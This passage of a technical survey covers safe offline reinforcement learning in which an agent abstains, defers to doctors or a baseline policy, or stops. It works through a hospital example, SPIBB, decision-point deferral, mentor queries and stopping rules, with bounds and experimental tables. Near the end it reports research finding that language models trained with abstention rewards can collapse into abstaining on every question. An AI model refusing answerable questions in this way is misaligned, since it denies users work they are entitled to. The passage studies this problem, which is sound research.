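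## What follows if refusal returns control to an existing policy or a person?

In the designs so far, a refused action earns nothing or the worst possible return. A hospital has a better option, because its doctors were treating patients before the agent arrived and can take over when a test fails. This also changes the goal. The agent no longer has to come close to the best policy that the data cover. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has to do no worse than the existing policy, called the baseline, up to a stated error ζ:

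J(learned) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ

Researchers call this safe policy improvement. A standard identity shows why handing back control helps. The advantage of an action is the change in expected return if the agent takes that action once and the baseline makes every later decision. Then

J(learned) − J(baseline) = (the average advantage of the learned policy's actions) / (1 − γ)

where the average runs over the states the learned policy visits and gives later steps less weight. Wherever the learned policy acts as the baseline would, the advantage averages zero, however few records there are. Only changes can do harm. Suppose the doctors themselves take refused actions in 20% of ten-day episodes. The exit term in the gate's bound then allows a loss of up to 2 relative to their usual practice. If the agent hands those decisions back, it loses nothing on them.

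The guarantee is only as good as the baseline. An agent that copies bad doctors exactly satisfies it with ζ = 0.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, apply this idea to finite tables. Their algorithm, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N_min records as uncertain.
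2. Build a model of the environment from the recorded frequencies.
3. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. Give the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value. Re-evaluate the policy in the model and repeat until it stops changing.

In the hospital example, the doctors give treatment C to 0.1% of patients. With N_min = 30, the agent also gives C to 0.1% and gives A to everyone else. It earns just under 0.50 per patient, compared with 0.48 for the doctors. C's one lucky record still enters the backup, but with a weight of 0.001, so the estimated value of Tuesday's situation is 0.5005. The agent therefore correctly chooses the drug on Monday.

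If C's only patient had done badly, the agent would still give C to one patient in 1,000. A relaxed version lets the agent lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. This version has no safety proof, as *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) also notes, but it was safer and earned more reward in most of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues.

For S states, A actions and a largest possible return of V, the bound for the strict version is

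J(learned) ≥ J(baseline) + [Ĵ(learned) − Ĵ(baseline)] − (4V/(1−γ)) · √((2/N_min) · log(2SA·2^S/δ))

Here Ĵ is the expected return in the estimated model, so the bracket is the estimated improvement. If this improvement exceeds the last term, the agent is guaranteed to beat the baseline. Quadrupling N_min halves the last term, but it also lets the agent change fewer actions, which tends to shrink the estimated improvement. An earlier theorem used the smallest count in the whole dataset instead of N_min, which made it useless whenever some action was rare.

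For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, setting N_min to 20 still gives an error term of 128, although no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 takes about 33 million records of every state-action pair the agent may change.

In practice, Laroche and colleagues got good results with thresholds (N_min) of 5 to 20. One test used a five-by-five grid in which a move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the best policy's was 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Planning without any safeguard improved on the baseline on average, but some runs were disastrous even with large datasets. Subtracting a penalty for rare actions matched SPIBB's average when the penalty's coefficient was 0.003. At 0.002 or less, the agent behaved as if there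 were no penalty. At 0.004 or more, it tended to stay in the middle of the grid, which the data covered well, and ignore the goal. SPIBB was much less sensitive to N_min than the penalty method was to its coefficient.

They also tested randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. When it was barely better than acting at random, planning without a safeguard earned more reward and was safer, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.

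### When the baseline has to be estimated

SPIBB requires the probability that the baseline chooses each action. If the baseline is a computer program, someone can look these probabilities up. Doctors can't usually state theirs, so the agent has to estimate them from the records, and it relies on the estimates most where it has the fewest records. For example, the only recorded patient with the unusual complication received treatment D, so the estimated baseline always chooses D for that complication, and SPIBB copies it, even if most doctors would have chosen something else.

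Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that a guarantee relative to the true baseline survives, with an extra error of

(2R/(1−γ)) · √((3SA + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N))

R is the largest reward, N is the number of recorded episodes, and the probability that the bound fails rises by 2δ′. Raising N_min can't reduce this extra error. As they point out, if it could, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-optimal performance. In the 25-state example, with R = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, keeping the extra error to 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes.

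The main experiment uses a simulated helicopter with nine actions and 1,000 datasets of each size. It also includes Soft-SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the cutoff with a limit on how far the agent can move from the baseline in each state. The agent multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's uncertainty, and the sum may not exceed the limit. Where the baseline is estimated, a neural network learned to imitate it.

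| Method | Average return, 3,000 transitions | Beats the baseline | Average return, 10,000 transitions | Beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | – |
| Estimated baseline alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
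| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Penalty for rare actions | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |

Using an estimated baseline does little harm to safety with 10,000 transitions, but with 3,000, SPIBB performs worse than the true baseline on about four in ten datasets, which is hard to call safe. On randomly generated tabular problems with 50 states, by contrast, Simão and colleagues found that the estimated baseline gave slightly better average results than the true one.

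### Changing only well-documented decisions

An agent that works alongside doctors doesn't have to imitate them. It can leave the decision to them. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, build their algorithm, Decision Points RL, around this option:

1. For each state, average the returns that followed in the records. Do the same for each action taken there.
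2. Allow an action if it has at least N_min records and its average return is no lower than the state's.
3. Call a state a decision point if it has at least one allowed action. In every other state, output "defer".
4. Treat the stretch from one decision point to the next as a single step, and plan which allowed action to take at each.

In the hospital example, the average over all 1,000 patients is 0.48. Treatment A passes with an average of 0.50, B fails because its average is too low, and C fails because it has too few records, so the agent recommends A. For the patient with the unusual complication, the agent defers and a doctor decides whether to give D. The agent needs the average return under the baseline only at decision points, where at least N_min records support that average, so it doesn't need to know what doctors usually do in rare states.

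Averaging whole returns also avoids a problem with gates inside the Bellman backup. Suppose 400 patients received a treatment and did well, but their conditions afterwards varied so much that no later state has more than a few records. The filter of Liu and colleagues refuses the actions in all those later states and so gives the treatment almost no value, despite the 400 good outcomes. The filter did badly on a problem like this that Sharma and colleagues constructed, even with fairly large datasets.

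Their bound is

J(learned) ≥ J(baseline) − (V/(1−γ)) · √((1/N_min) · log(M/δ))

where M is the number of state-action pairs with at least N_min records. The proof uses the identity from the start of this section. Every allowed action has an estimated advantage of at least zero, so its true advantage can't be far below zero, and deferred decisions contribute nothing. The argument works whichever allowed action the planner picks, so errors in the planner's model can't invalidate it.

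In the 25-state example, even if all 100 pairs pass, about 304,000 records per pair reduce this bound's error to 0.1, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB's bound requires. Extra data on rare pairs don't loosen this bound either. But it never guarantees an improvement, because its right-hand side is always below the baseline's return, whereas SPIBB's bound can guarantee one if the estimated gain is large enough.

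A version for continuous states counts records within a fixed distance instead of exact matches. If values within that distance differ by at most ε_r, the theorem adds an error of 3ε_r. Since the error can recur at every step, the proof seems to require 3ε_r/(1−γ), which is a hundred times larger for γ = 0.99.

Sharma and colleagues tested Decision Points RL on a ten-by-ten grid with a "careless" expert that acted optimally except in a few states, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. Over 500 datasets, the method matched the other methods' average return and did better in the worst runs. SPIBB did worse in its worst runs when it had to estimate the expert's policy. Decision Points RL also did well on five Atari games with 100,000 samples each.

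The medical test used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The agent trained on 500 patient histories, containing about 29,000 decisions, and chose among 16 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. With N_min = 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method with an estimated return above the clinicians' own. That estimate comes from past records, and no patient was treated on the agent's advice. Because the agent defers so often, it proposes few enough changes for a doctor to review.

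The guarantee assumes that whoever takes over acts like the doctors in the records. If the hospital calls a less experienced doctor, or if doctors lose practice because the agent handles the routine cases, deferred decisions may no longer have an average advantage of zero.

### Handing over now or later

The patient may already be in a bad state by the time an agent defers to a doctor. Suppose the agent's treatment gives a reward of 0.6 today but leaves the patient in a state where a doctor can achieve only 0.2 tomorrow. If a doctor took over today, the reward would be 0.5 today and 0.6 tomorrow. A rule based only on today's reward keeps the agent in charge. Over both days, however, the total is 0.8 if the agent treats the patient today and 1.1 if the doctor does, so the agent should hand over now unless the penalty for using the doctor's time is more than 0.3.

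Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, make this comparison at every step. Their method keeps the agent's treatment policy fixed and learns only when to hand over to the expert. It samples many models of the environment from a distribution fitted to the records, with separate dynamics for each time step because patients and diseases change. Then it works backwards from the last step, comparing in each model the return if the agent acts now with the return if the expert acts now, minus a fixed penalty. Both returns allow for later handovers. The agent defers if the expert's option is better in more than a chosen share of the models.

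| Task | Agent alone | Expert alone | With handover | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first study | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, second study | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% |

The combination did better than the expert alone in all four tasks, although the margin in the first HIV study is within the statistical error. The returns don't account for the expert's time. In the synthetic problem, the agent's policy raises the risk of reaching a penalized state several steps later. A version of the method that considered only the immediate reward always deferred in this problem, so it did no better than the expert. In the diabetes simulator, that version did almost as well as the full method, probably because the effects of insulin appear quickly.

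The HIV studies used the records of 32,960 patients. The "expert" was a standard therapy in the HIV studies and a trained program in the diabetes simulator, so no clinician took part in real time. Joshi and colleagues give no bound on performance.

They also split the variance of the outcome into a part that more data could reduce and a part due to chance. For one simulated diabetes patient, the reducible part was only 1% of the total. An elliptical norm measures only that part, so a gate based on it might well have let the agent continue where this method called the expert. Coverage still matters, though. In the first HIV study, using a single model instead of many reduced the return from 14.79 to 9.31.

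### Learning from the person who helps

None of these agents learns from the doctor it calls. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that learns from a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Some mistakes are irreversible, so the agent's score is its probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's probability minus its own. Ideally, both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero as T grows.

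Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any agent's regret approaches 1 if its rate of questions goes to zero. For example, suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks the mentor about 1,000 of the sections has to guess in the other 9,000 and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always avoids it.

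The positive result needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must be learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known class simple enough for an ordinary online learner to predict. Depending on the class, the situations may also have to be reasonably spread out. Second, knowledge must transfer between similar situations, in the sense that using the mentor's action from a situation at distance x loses at most L·x, for some constant L.

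The algorithm uses one assumption to limit the number of mistakes and the other to limit the loss from each. A standard online learner proposes an action and occasionally queries the mentor at random, so it seldom disagrees with the mentor. The agent takes the proposed action only if the mentor chose it in a stored situation within distance ε of the current one. Otherwise, it queries the mentor. The loss from a mistake is therefore at most Lε.

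Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to Markov decision processes in which some states can never be left. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. With n features, regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Both therefore go to zero per step, but very slowly when there are many features. The per-step rate takes 10,000 steps to fall to a tenth with one feature, and 10²² steps with ten. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

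### Why the dataset has to grow

The agent stores the mentor's answer about each unfamiliar situation, so its questions become rare, for much the same reason that a core set stops growing. If the dataset is fixed, as with the elliptical gate, questions may not become rare.

The regret guarantee fails as well. A mistake in a familiar situation can add as much as Lε to the regret, so the total over T decisions can reach LεT. The theorem controls this total by using a smaller ε when T is larger, and new answers cover the situations that become unfamiliar as a result. With fixed data, a smaller ε only makes more patients unfamiliar. If L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hospital's regret from these mistakes could reach 100 over 10,000 patients. The hospital can reduce that risk only by calling doctors more often.

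If the hospital stores the doctors' answers and retrains the agent on them, the agent's questions can become rare again. Retraining did not help the agent that refused treatment C, because it needed data on how well C works. An agent that only has to match the doctor needs data on what the doctor would do, which each call provides. The hospital's old records also contain this kind of data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with such a dataset could greatly improve their bounds.

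## What can be guaranteed when abstaining has a fixed price or ends the task?

The guarantees relative to a baseline don't account for the doctor's time, so an agent that defers on every patient satisfies them. A fixed penalty for each deferral gives the agent a reason to act when it can. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of this idea to C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 and 1970.

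### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares r*(x), the lowest expected loss that any decision achieves on an input x, with c, the price of abstaining. The rule is to decide if r*(x) < c and abstain if r*(x) > c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states this as the best strategy. The rule minimises the average loss, counting c as the loss from abstaining, because it picks the option with the lower expected loss for each input separately.

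Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for abstaining. With two possible diagnoses, the rule is to name one only if its probability is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

A hospital may be unable to set a price for abstaining, for instance because it measures patient harm and doctors' time in different units. It could instead cap the error rate among the decisions the agent makes, or fix the share of patients the agent must handle. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, a cutoff on expected loss. If the doctors can take only 20% of patients, the agent should refer the 20% with the highest expected loss.

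### Where a price and a coverage gate disagree

Count a patient's loss as 1 minus the reward, and suppose that calling a doctor costs 0.60 in total, including the doctor's time and the chance that the doctor fails too. Calling a doctor is then worth a reward of 0.40. Compare Chow's rule with a gate that requires 30 records:

| Best available treatment | Records | Expected loss | Chow's rule | Gate |
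|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard drug that works for 30% of such patients | 900 | 0.70 | call a doctor | allow |
| A new vitamin supplement, with rewards between 0.95 and 1 whatever happens | 2 | at most 0.05 | act | refuse |

The gate allows the drug because the hospital has good evidence about its effect, even though that evidence shows it works badly. It refuses the supplement even though little can go wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the two reasons for abstaining ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if the outcome varies too much, or the model is too simple, for an accurate prediction. More records may not help with such cases. A case is novel if it differs too much from the training data. An elliptical gate detects only novelty because it doesn't use the predicted reward.

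Chow's rule has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that the agent knows the expected loss. An agent that uses its own estimates instead will give treatment C, which has an estimated loss of zero based on its single record. The rule was right about the supplement only because the hospital knew from other sources that the stakes were low, which two records could not have established.

A pessimistic agent can account for both. It treats "call a doctor" as one more action, with a known value of 0.40 and therefore no penalty, and picks the action with the highest lower estimate. It gives treatment A, whose lower estimate is 0.45, but calls a doctor instead of giving the standard drug, whose lower estimate is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. It also calls a doctor for the patient with the rare complication, because all three lower estimates for that patient were negative. If the penalties are valid,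 then with high probability the chosen action always has a value of at least 0.40, so the agent does no worse than if it called a doctor every time.

The argument extends to several days if abstaining ends the episode and pays a fixed amount g, between 0 and the maximum return H. When the comparator takes a refused action, the agent's estimated value is then at least g instead of 0, so the elliptical gate's bound becomes

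suboptimality ≤ 2Hβτ + (H − g) · (the comparator's exit probability)

With H = 10, g = 4 and an exit probability of 20%, the exit term falls from 2 to 1.2. But the hospital must actually receive g when the agent stops. If someone sets g too high to encourage caution, the agent will stop too often, and the bound will include rewards that no patient gets.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

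Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, define the reward for abstaining differently. They study a single choice between two treatments, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Abstaining earns a small bonus p plus the average of the two treatments' outcomes, which is what choosing by coin flip would earn on average.

Abstaining is the best option when the treatments differ by less than 2p. If p is 0.05 and the treatments earn 0.52 and 0.48 for some patient, abstaining earns 0.55, which is more than either. If they earn 0.70 and 0.30, abstaining still earns 0.55, but the better treatment earns more. If they earn 0.30 and 0.10, the agent should give the first, even though it would call a doctor under Chow's rule with the hospital's fixed price.

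The agent doesn't know these averages. It has a set of candidate policies, such as all decision trees of depth three, and finds the close calls as follows:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value. The estimate weights each record by one over the probability that the doctors chose that treatment for such a patient, so that rarely chosen treatments count fully.
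3. Keep every policy whose estimated value is nearly as high. A policy that differs from the best one on many patients gets more leeway, because the difference between their estimated values is noisier.
4. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
5. On the second half, pick the changed policy with the highest estimated value, counting the bonus for abstaining.

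Suppose two policies differ only in how they treat patients over 80, and the agent can't tell from the records which is better. It replaces the second policy with one that abstains for those patients and otherwise agrees with the first. The agent never has to estimate how much the treatments differ for any one patient, which can be much harder than finding a good simple policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstaining policy falls short of the best candidate by at most a constant times

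(v·log(n/v) + log(1/δ)) / (p·n·κ²)

The number of records is n, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidates' decisions can be. The doctors must give each treatment with probability at least κ to every kind of patient. Ignoring the logarithm, a hundred times as many records make this bound a hundred times smaller.

Without the bonus, the agent has to replace each abstention with a coin flip, and the bound is of order (1/κ)·√((v·log(n/v) + log(1/δ))/n). A hundred times as many records then reduce it only tenfold. The bound shrinks faster with the bonus because the bonus offsets the small losses on close decisions, which take the most data to avoid. The agent is compared with the best candidate, which never abstains and so gets no bonus.

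The first bound has the faster rate but, ignoring constants, it is smaller than the second only when n exceeds (v·log(n/v) + log(1/δ))/(p²κ²). With v = 5, p = 0.05, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2.8 million records.

The condition on κ, strict overlap, excludes the problem that a coverage gate is meant to solve. If doctors give one of the treatments to 0.1% of patients, 1/κ² is a million. If they never give it to some kind of patient, κ is zero and there is no bound. If doctors don't record how they choose, the agent must estimate their probabilities, which adds another error. Sawarni and colleagues show that this added error can be negligible if the errors in the estimated probabilities and outcomes both shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4).

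Sawarni and colleagues give one way to justify the bonus without involving a doctor. Suppose that outcomes may have shifted by up to α on average since the hospital collected its records. In the worst case, committing to a treatment loses α, but a coin flip loses only α/2, because the shift can't lower the outcomes of both treatments by the full α at once. Maximising the worst-case outcome is therefore equivalent to maximising the value with a bonus of p = α/2. If the hospital fears a shift of 0.1, p should be 0.05.

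They also replace abstentions with a baseline policy and test the resulting policy on held-out data before accepting it. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method found improvements more often than the competing methods and kept the rate of harmful changes at or below the 5% target. With 500 or fewer records, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

### Stopping when the environment has changed

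A candidate policy can also serve as a warning when an agent moves to a new hospital. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that imitates an expert. The agent has m complete records of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, and n records of the same expert in the environment where it will be used, which show only the states. At the new hospital, for example, the agent can see how patients' conditions developed but not what the doctors gave them.

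The agent may stop at any step, which ends the episode. Goel and colleagues ask for two things:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the agent stops in at most a fraction ε of episodes.
- Soundness: in the new environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's by at most ε. The expert's cost also counts only up to the point where the same stopping rule would halt the episode.

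An agent that always stops is sound but not complete, and one that never stops is complete but may not be sound.

### Validator policies

The SeqRejectron algorithm first lists every candidate policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions. The agent follows one of them, the base policy, and uses a few others as validators. It stops at the first state where any validator would act differently from the base policy.

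Suppose no patient in the training records had a blood pressure between 85 and 90. The rules "give the drug below 90" and "give the drug below 85" then both fit the records perfectly. When a patient at the new hospital has a reading of 87, the rules conflict, so the agent stops.

Using every matching policy as a validator would be safe, but the agent would stop constantly, even in the training environment, because a rich set of candidates contains some policy that disagrees with the base at almost any unrecorded state. Goel and colleagues prove that a few validators are enough. Their argument considers an opponent who draws a matching policy at random and wins on a trajectory if that policy departs from the base strictly earlier than all K validators do. If the algorithm knew the opponent's distribution, it could draw its validators from the same one. All K + 1 policies would then be interchangeable,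 so the opponent's would be strictly the earliest to depart with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

By the minimax theorem from game theory, this implies that a single way of drawing validators works against every opponent, including the unknown expert. With 20 validators, the rule stops too late to catch the base policy's first departure from the expert on at most 1 in 21 of the recorded trajectories, on average. The algorithm needs the state-only records for this guarantee because they show which states the expert reaches in the new environment, and therefore where disagreements matter.

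For a finite set Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, the main theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from a small computational error, it gives

stopping rate in the training environment ≤ Z/m

regret before stopping in the new environment ≤ C_max · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · log|Π| + log(5/δ)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. C_max is the largest possible cost of an episode, and η is a setting that trades more validators for fewer late stops. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, Z is about 1,950. With 100,000 records of each kind, the agent stops in at most 2% of training episodes, and its regret is at most 22% of C_max.

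The number of steps affects both bounds only through C_max and the size of Π. Testing each step separately would require a number of records that grows with the square of the episode's length. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, another version of the algorithm has an error that more data can't remove. When the best candidate departs from the expert in a fraction Δ of episodes, that error is of order √Δ, so Δ = 1% can mean an error of about 10%.

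### What happens after the agent stops

Regret counts only the costs before the agent stops. Suppose the agent stops on the first morning for every patient at the new hospital. Neither it nor the truncated expert has incurred any cost, so its regret is zero and it is perfectly sound. Completeness doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the old hospital.

Goel and colleagues bound the stopping rate in the new environment by Z/m plus the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's state trajectories in the two environments. This distance can be large even if each day looks fairly similar. If every day carries a 5% chance of a condition that never occurs in the training environment, about 40% of ten-day stays include that condition. If the patient population is unfamiliar enough, the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows the agent to stop every time.

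Because the patient still needs care after the agent stops, a second measure, switched regret, lets the expert finish the episode and counts the cost of the whole episode. The general bound for this measure covers policies that choose at random. The part of the bound that depends on the complete records shrinks like m^(−1/4), where m is the number of those records, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many. The rate improves to about m^(−1/3) when the expert's results vary little. The bound also assumes that the expert can take over at any moment at no cost.

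Goel and colleagues used this second measure in their experiments. They trained agents on 30 complete demonstrations, then made the environment harder, for example by adding 40% to a pendulum's mass or cutting a walking robot's motor torque to 40%. They approximated the set of matching policies with separately trained networks. The table shows what share of the gap between the unaided agent and the expert was closed by the combination.

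| Environment | Share of the gap closed | Training episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures include what the expert earned after taking over, and a large change in the environment can make the agent stop in nearly every episode. In all five environments, stopping on disagreement did much better than handing over in a random share of episodes. Choosing the validators carefully clearly helped only for the pendulum. There, when both rules could stop in 5% of training episodes, randomly chosen validators left 27% of the gap open, compared with 0.2% for carefully chosen ones. In the other four environments, the two kinds of validators did about equally well.

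The validators also have to be able to disagree with the base policy. For the walking robot, near copies of the base policy closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to differ from it on the new environment's states closed 51%. Stopping didn't help when the robot received a single shove at the start, because the states that followed looked like those in training.

### When one mistake can outweigh everything else

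The results so far assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) drops that assumption. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x of d numbers and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent has no mentor to ask and learns nothing by abstaining.

The distance of x from the origin measures how unfamiliar x is. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance. The agent can therefore rule out a disaster near the origin but not far from it.

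Liaw and Plaut first show that if the average distance of the inputs is infinite, which happens when extreme inputs are common enough, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Early exploration can therefore be very harmful, yet most standard learning algorithms begin by trying everything once.

Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose L = 1 and all 1,000 inputs lie at distance 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. The agent can find out which only by committing, and doing so even once loses 999 in the bad case. If it never commits, it misses out on 1,000 in the good case. Whatever the agent does, its regret in one of the two cases is proportional to the number of rounds.

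Their algorithm handles the situations in between. It always abstains at distances beyond about ln T and divides the region inside into small cubes. In each cube, it commits until the results show that committing there does worse than abstaining, and then abstains there for good. With T = 10,000, the trusted region has a radius of about 9.2, so a single trial can lose only about 9L. For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

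(L + σ²) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (ln T)^(d+1) + T · (the chance that an input lies beyond ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Both terms grow more slowly than T, so regret per round goes to zero. The second term is the price of always abstaining on distant inputs. If the chance of an input beyond distance r falls only like 1/r, this term is about 1,100 for 10,000 rounds.

The first term gets worse quickly as d grows. Even ignoring the logarithms, cutting its per-round value to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds with one feature and 10¹² times as many with ten. The algorithm also has to know L, and a hospital that underestimates L will trust a region where disasters can happen.

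An offline agent can use only part of this method. It can refuse inputs that are too far away, but it can't try a cube to learn whether committing there is worthwhile. In a nearby cube without records, Liaw and Plaut's agent commits because the possible loss is tolerable and the result will guide later decisions. An agent with a fixed dataset can't learn from the result, so it could repeat the same wrong commitment in every round.

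### Stopping a language model's reasoning

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a similar problem, when a language model should give up on a long solution. Abstaining ends the solution and gives a fixed reward g. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward for continuing is the probability that the final answer will be correct. The model stops when this probability falls below g. If g is 0.4 and the probability is 0.3, stopping raises the expected reward by 0.1.

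With exact values, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing, but it can stop too early. Suppose the probability is 0.35, but the next line will reveal whether it is 0.7 or 0, which are equally likely. Stopping now earns a reward of 0.4, while waiting one line and then deciding earns 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is the best possible only if the model already writes the best possible solutions.

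A small neural network estimates the probability from the model's internal activity. The Phi-3 model answered 16% of competition mathematics problems correctly. Stopping 90% of its attempts raised accuracy on the rest to 64%, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Researchers could generate and check as many complete solutions as they needed to train the estimator, but a hospital can't collect outcomes this way for an untried treatment.

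Another approach is to train the model with a fixed reward for abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. This is Chow's rule again, but trained models don't reliably follow it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, and the share of questions answered barely moved.

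*KARL* (2026) attributes this to the way training compares several answers to the same question. When all are wrong or abstentions, abstaining always scores above average, so the model soon abstains every time. The scores then become equal and learning stops. Zhang and colleagues recommend training for accuracy and applying a confidence threshold afterwards, so the threshold can still be adjusted.

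### Ellipse, disagreement, distance and value

The table below applies each kind of test to the standard drug that works for 30% of patients and to the supplement that can hardly make a difference.

| Test | What it needs | Standard drug, 900 records | Supplement, 2 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | features of the recorded actions | allows it | refuses it |
| Disagreement (SeqRejectron) | candidate policies that include the expert's | allows it if the doctors clearly use it | stops if the validators disagree |
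| Distance (Liaw and Plaut) | a scale of similarity and a limit on how fast rewards change | abstains once the results show that it does worse than abstaining | abstains if the patient is too unfamiliar |
| Value (Chow, Davidov and colleagues) | accurate estimates of the outcome | abstains | acts |

Only the value test directly accounts for the stakes, but the estimates it uses are least reliable where data are missing. The distance test resembles the ellipse test, because the elliptical norm is a distance from the origin, adjusted for how much data each direction has. If every direction had the same amount of data, the ellipse would be a circle and the two tests would be the same.

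The ellipse is also a kind of disagreement test. Among all the weight vectors that fit the data about as well as the regression solution, within the limit β, the largest possible difference from the regression's prediction for φ is exactly β·u(φ). The elliptical gate therefore refuses an action when plausible linear models give predictions of its value that differ too much, while SeqRejectron stops when plausible policies choose different actions.

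An elliptical gate can reject an action that a test based on disagreement about the decision would allow. Suppose the data place one treatment's value between 0.6 and 0.9 and the only alternative's between 0.1 and 0.3. A strict elliptical gate rejects both because neither value is known precisely enough. The disagreement test allows the first treatment because its value is higher in every plausible model.

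## How should the threshold be chosen?

A strict elliptical gate keeps prediction errors small but rejects more of the actions a good policy needs. The gate's bound, 2Hβτ + H · (the comparator's exit probability), has a term for each effect. The table applies the bound to ten-day episodes (H = 10) and three values of β.

| Threshold τ | Exit probability | Bound, β = 0.2 | Bound, β = 2 | Bound, β = 5 |
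|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 2.08 | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.50 | 2.30 | 5.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 4.05 | 10.05 |

With β = 2, loosening the gate from 0.02 to 0.05 adds 1.2 to the bound for prediction errors and removes 1.7 for exits. Loosening it further to 0.10 adds 2 and removes only 0.25, so 0.05 gives the lowest bound of the three. But 0.10 gives the lowest bound if β is 0.2, and 0.02 does if β is 5. Ranking the thresholds therefore requires a realistic β, and the theory supplies only a worst-case value.

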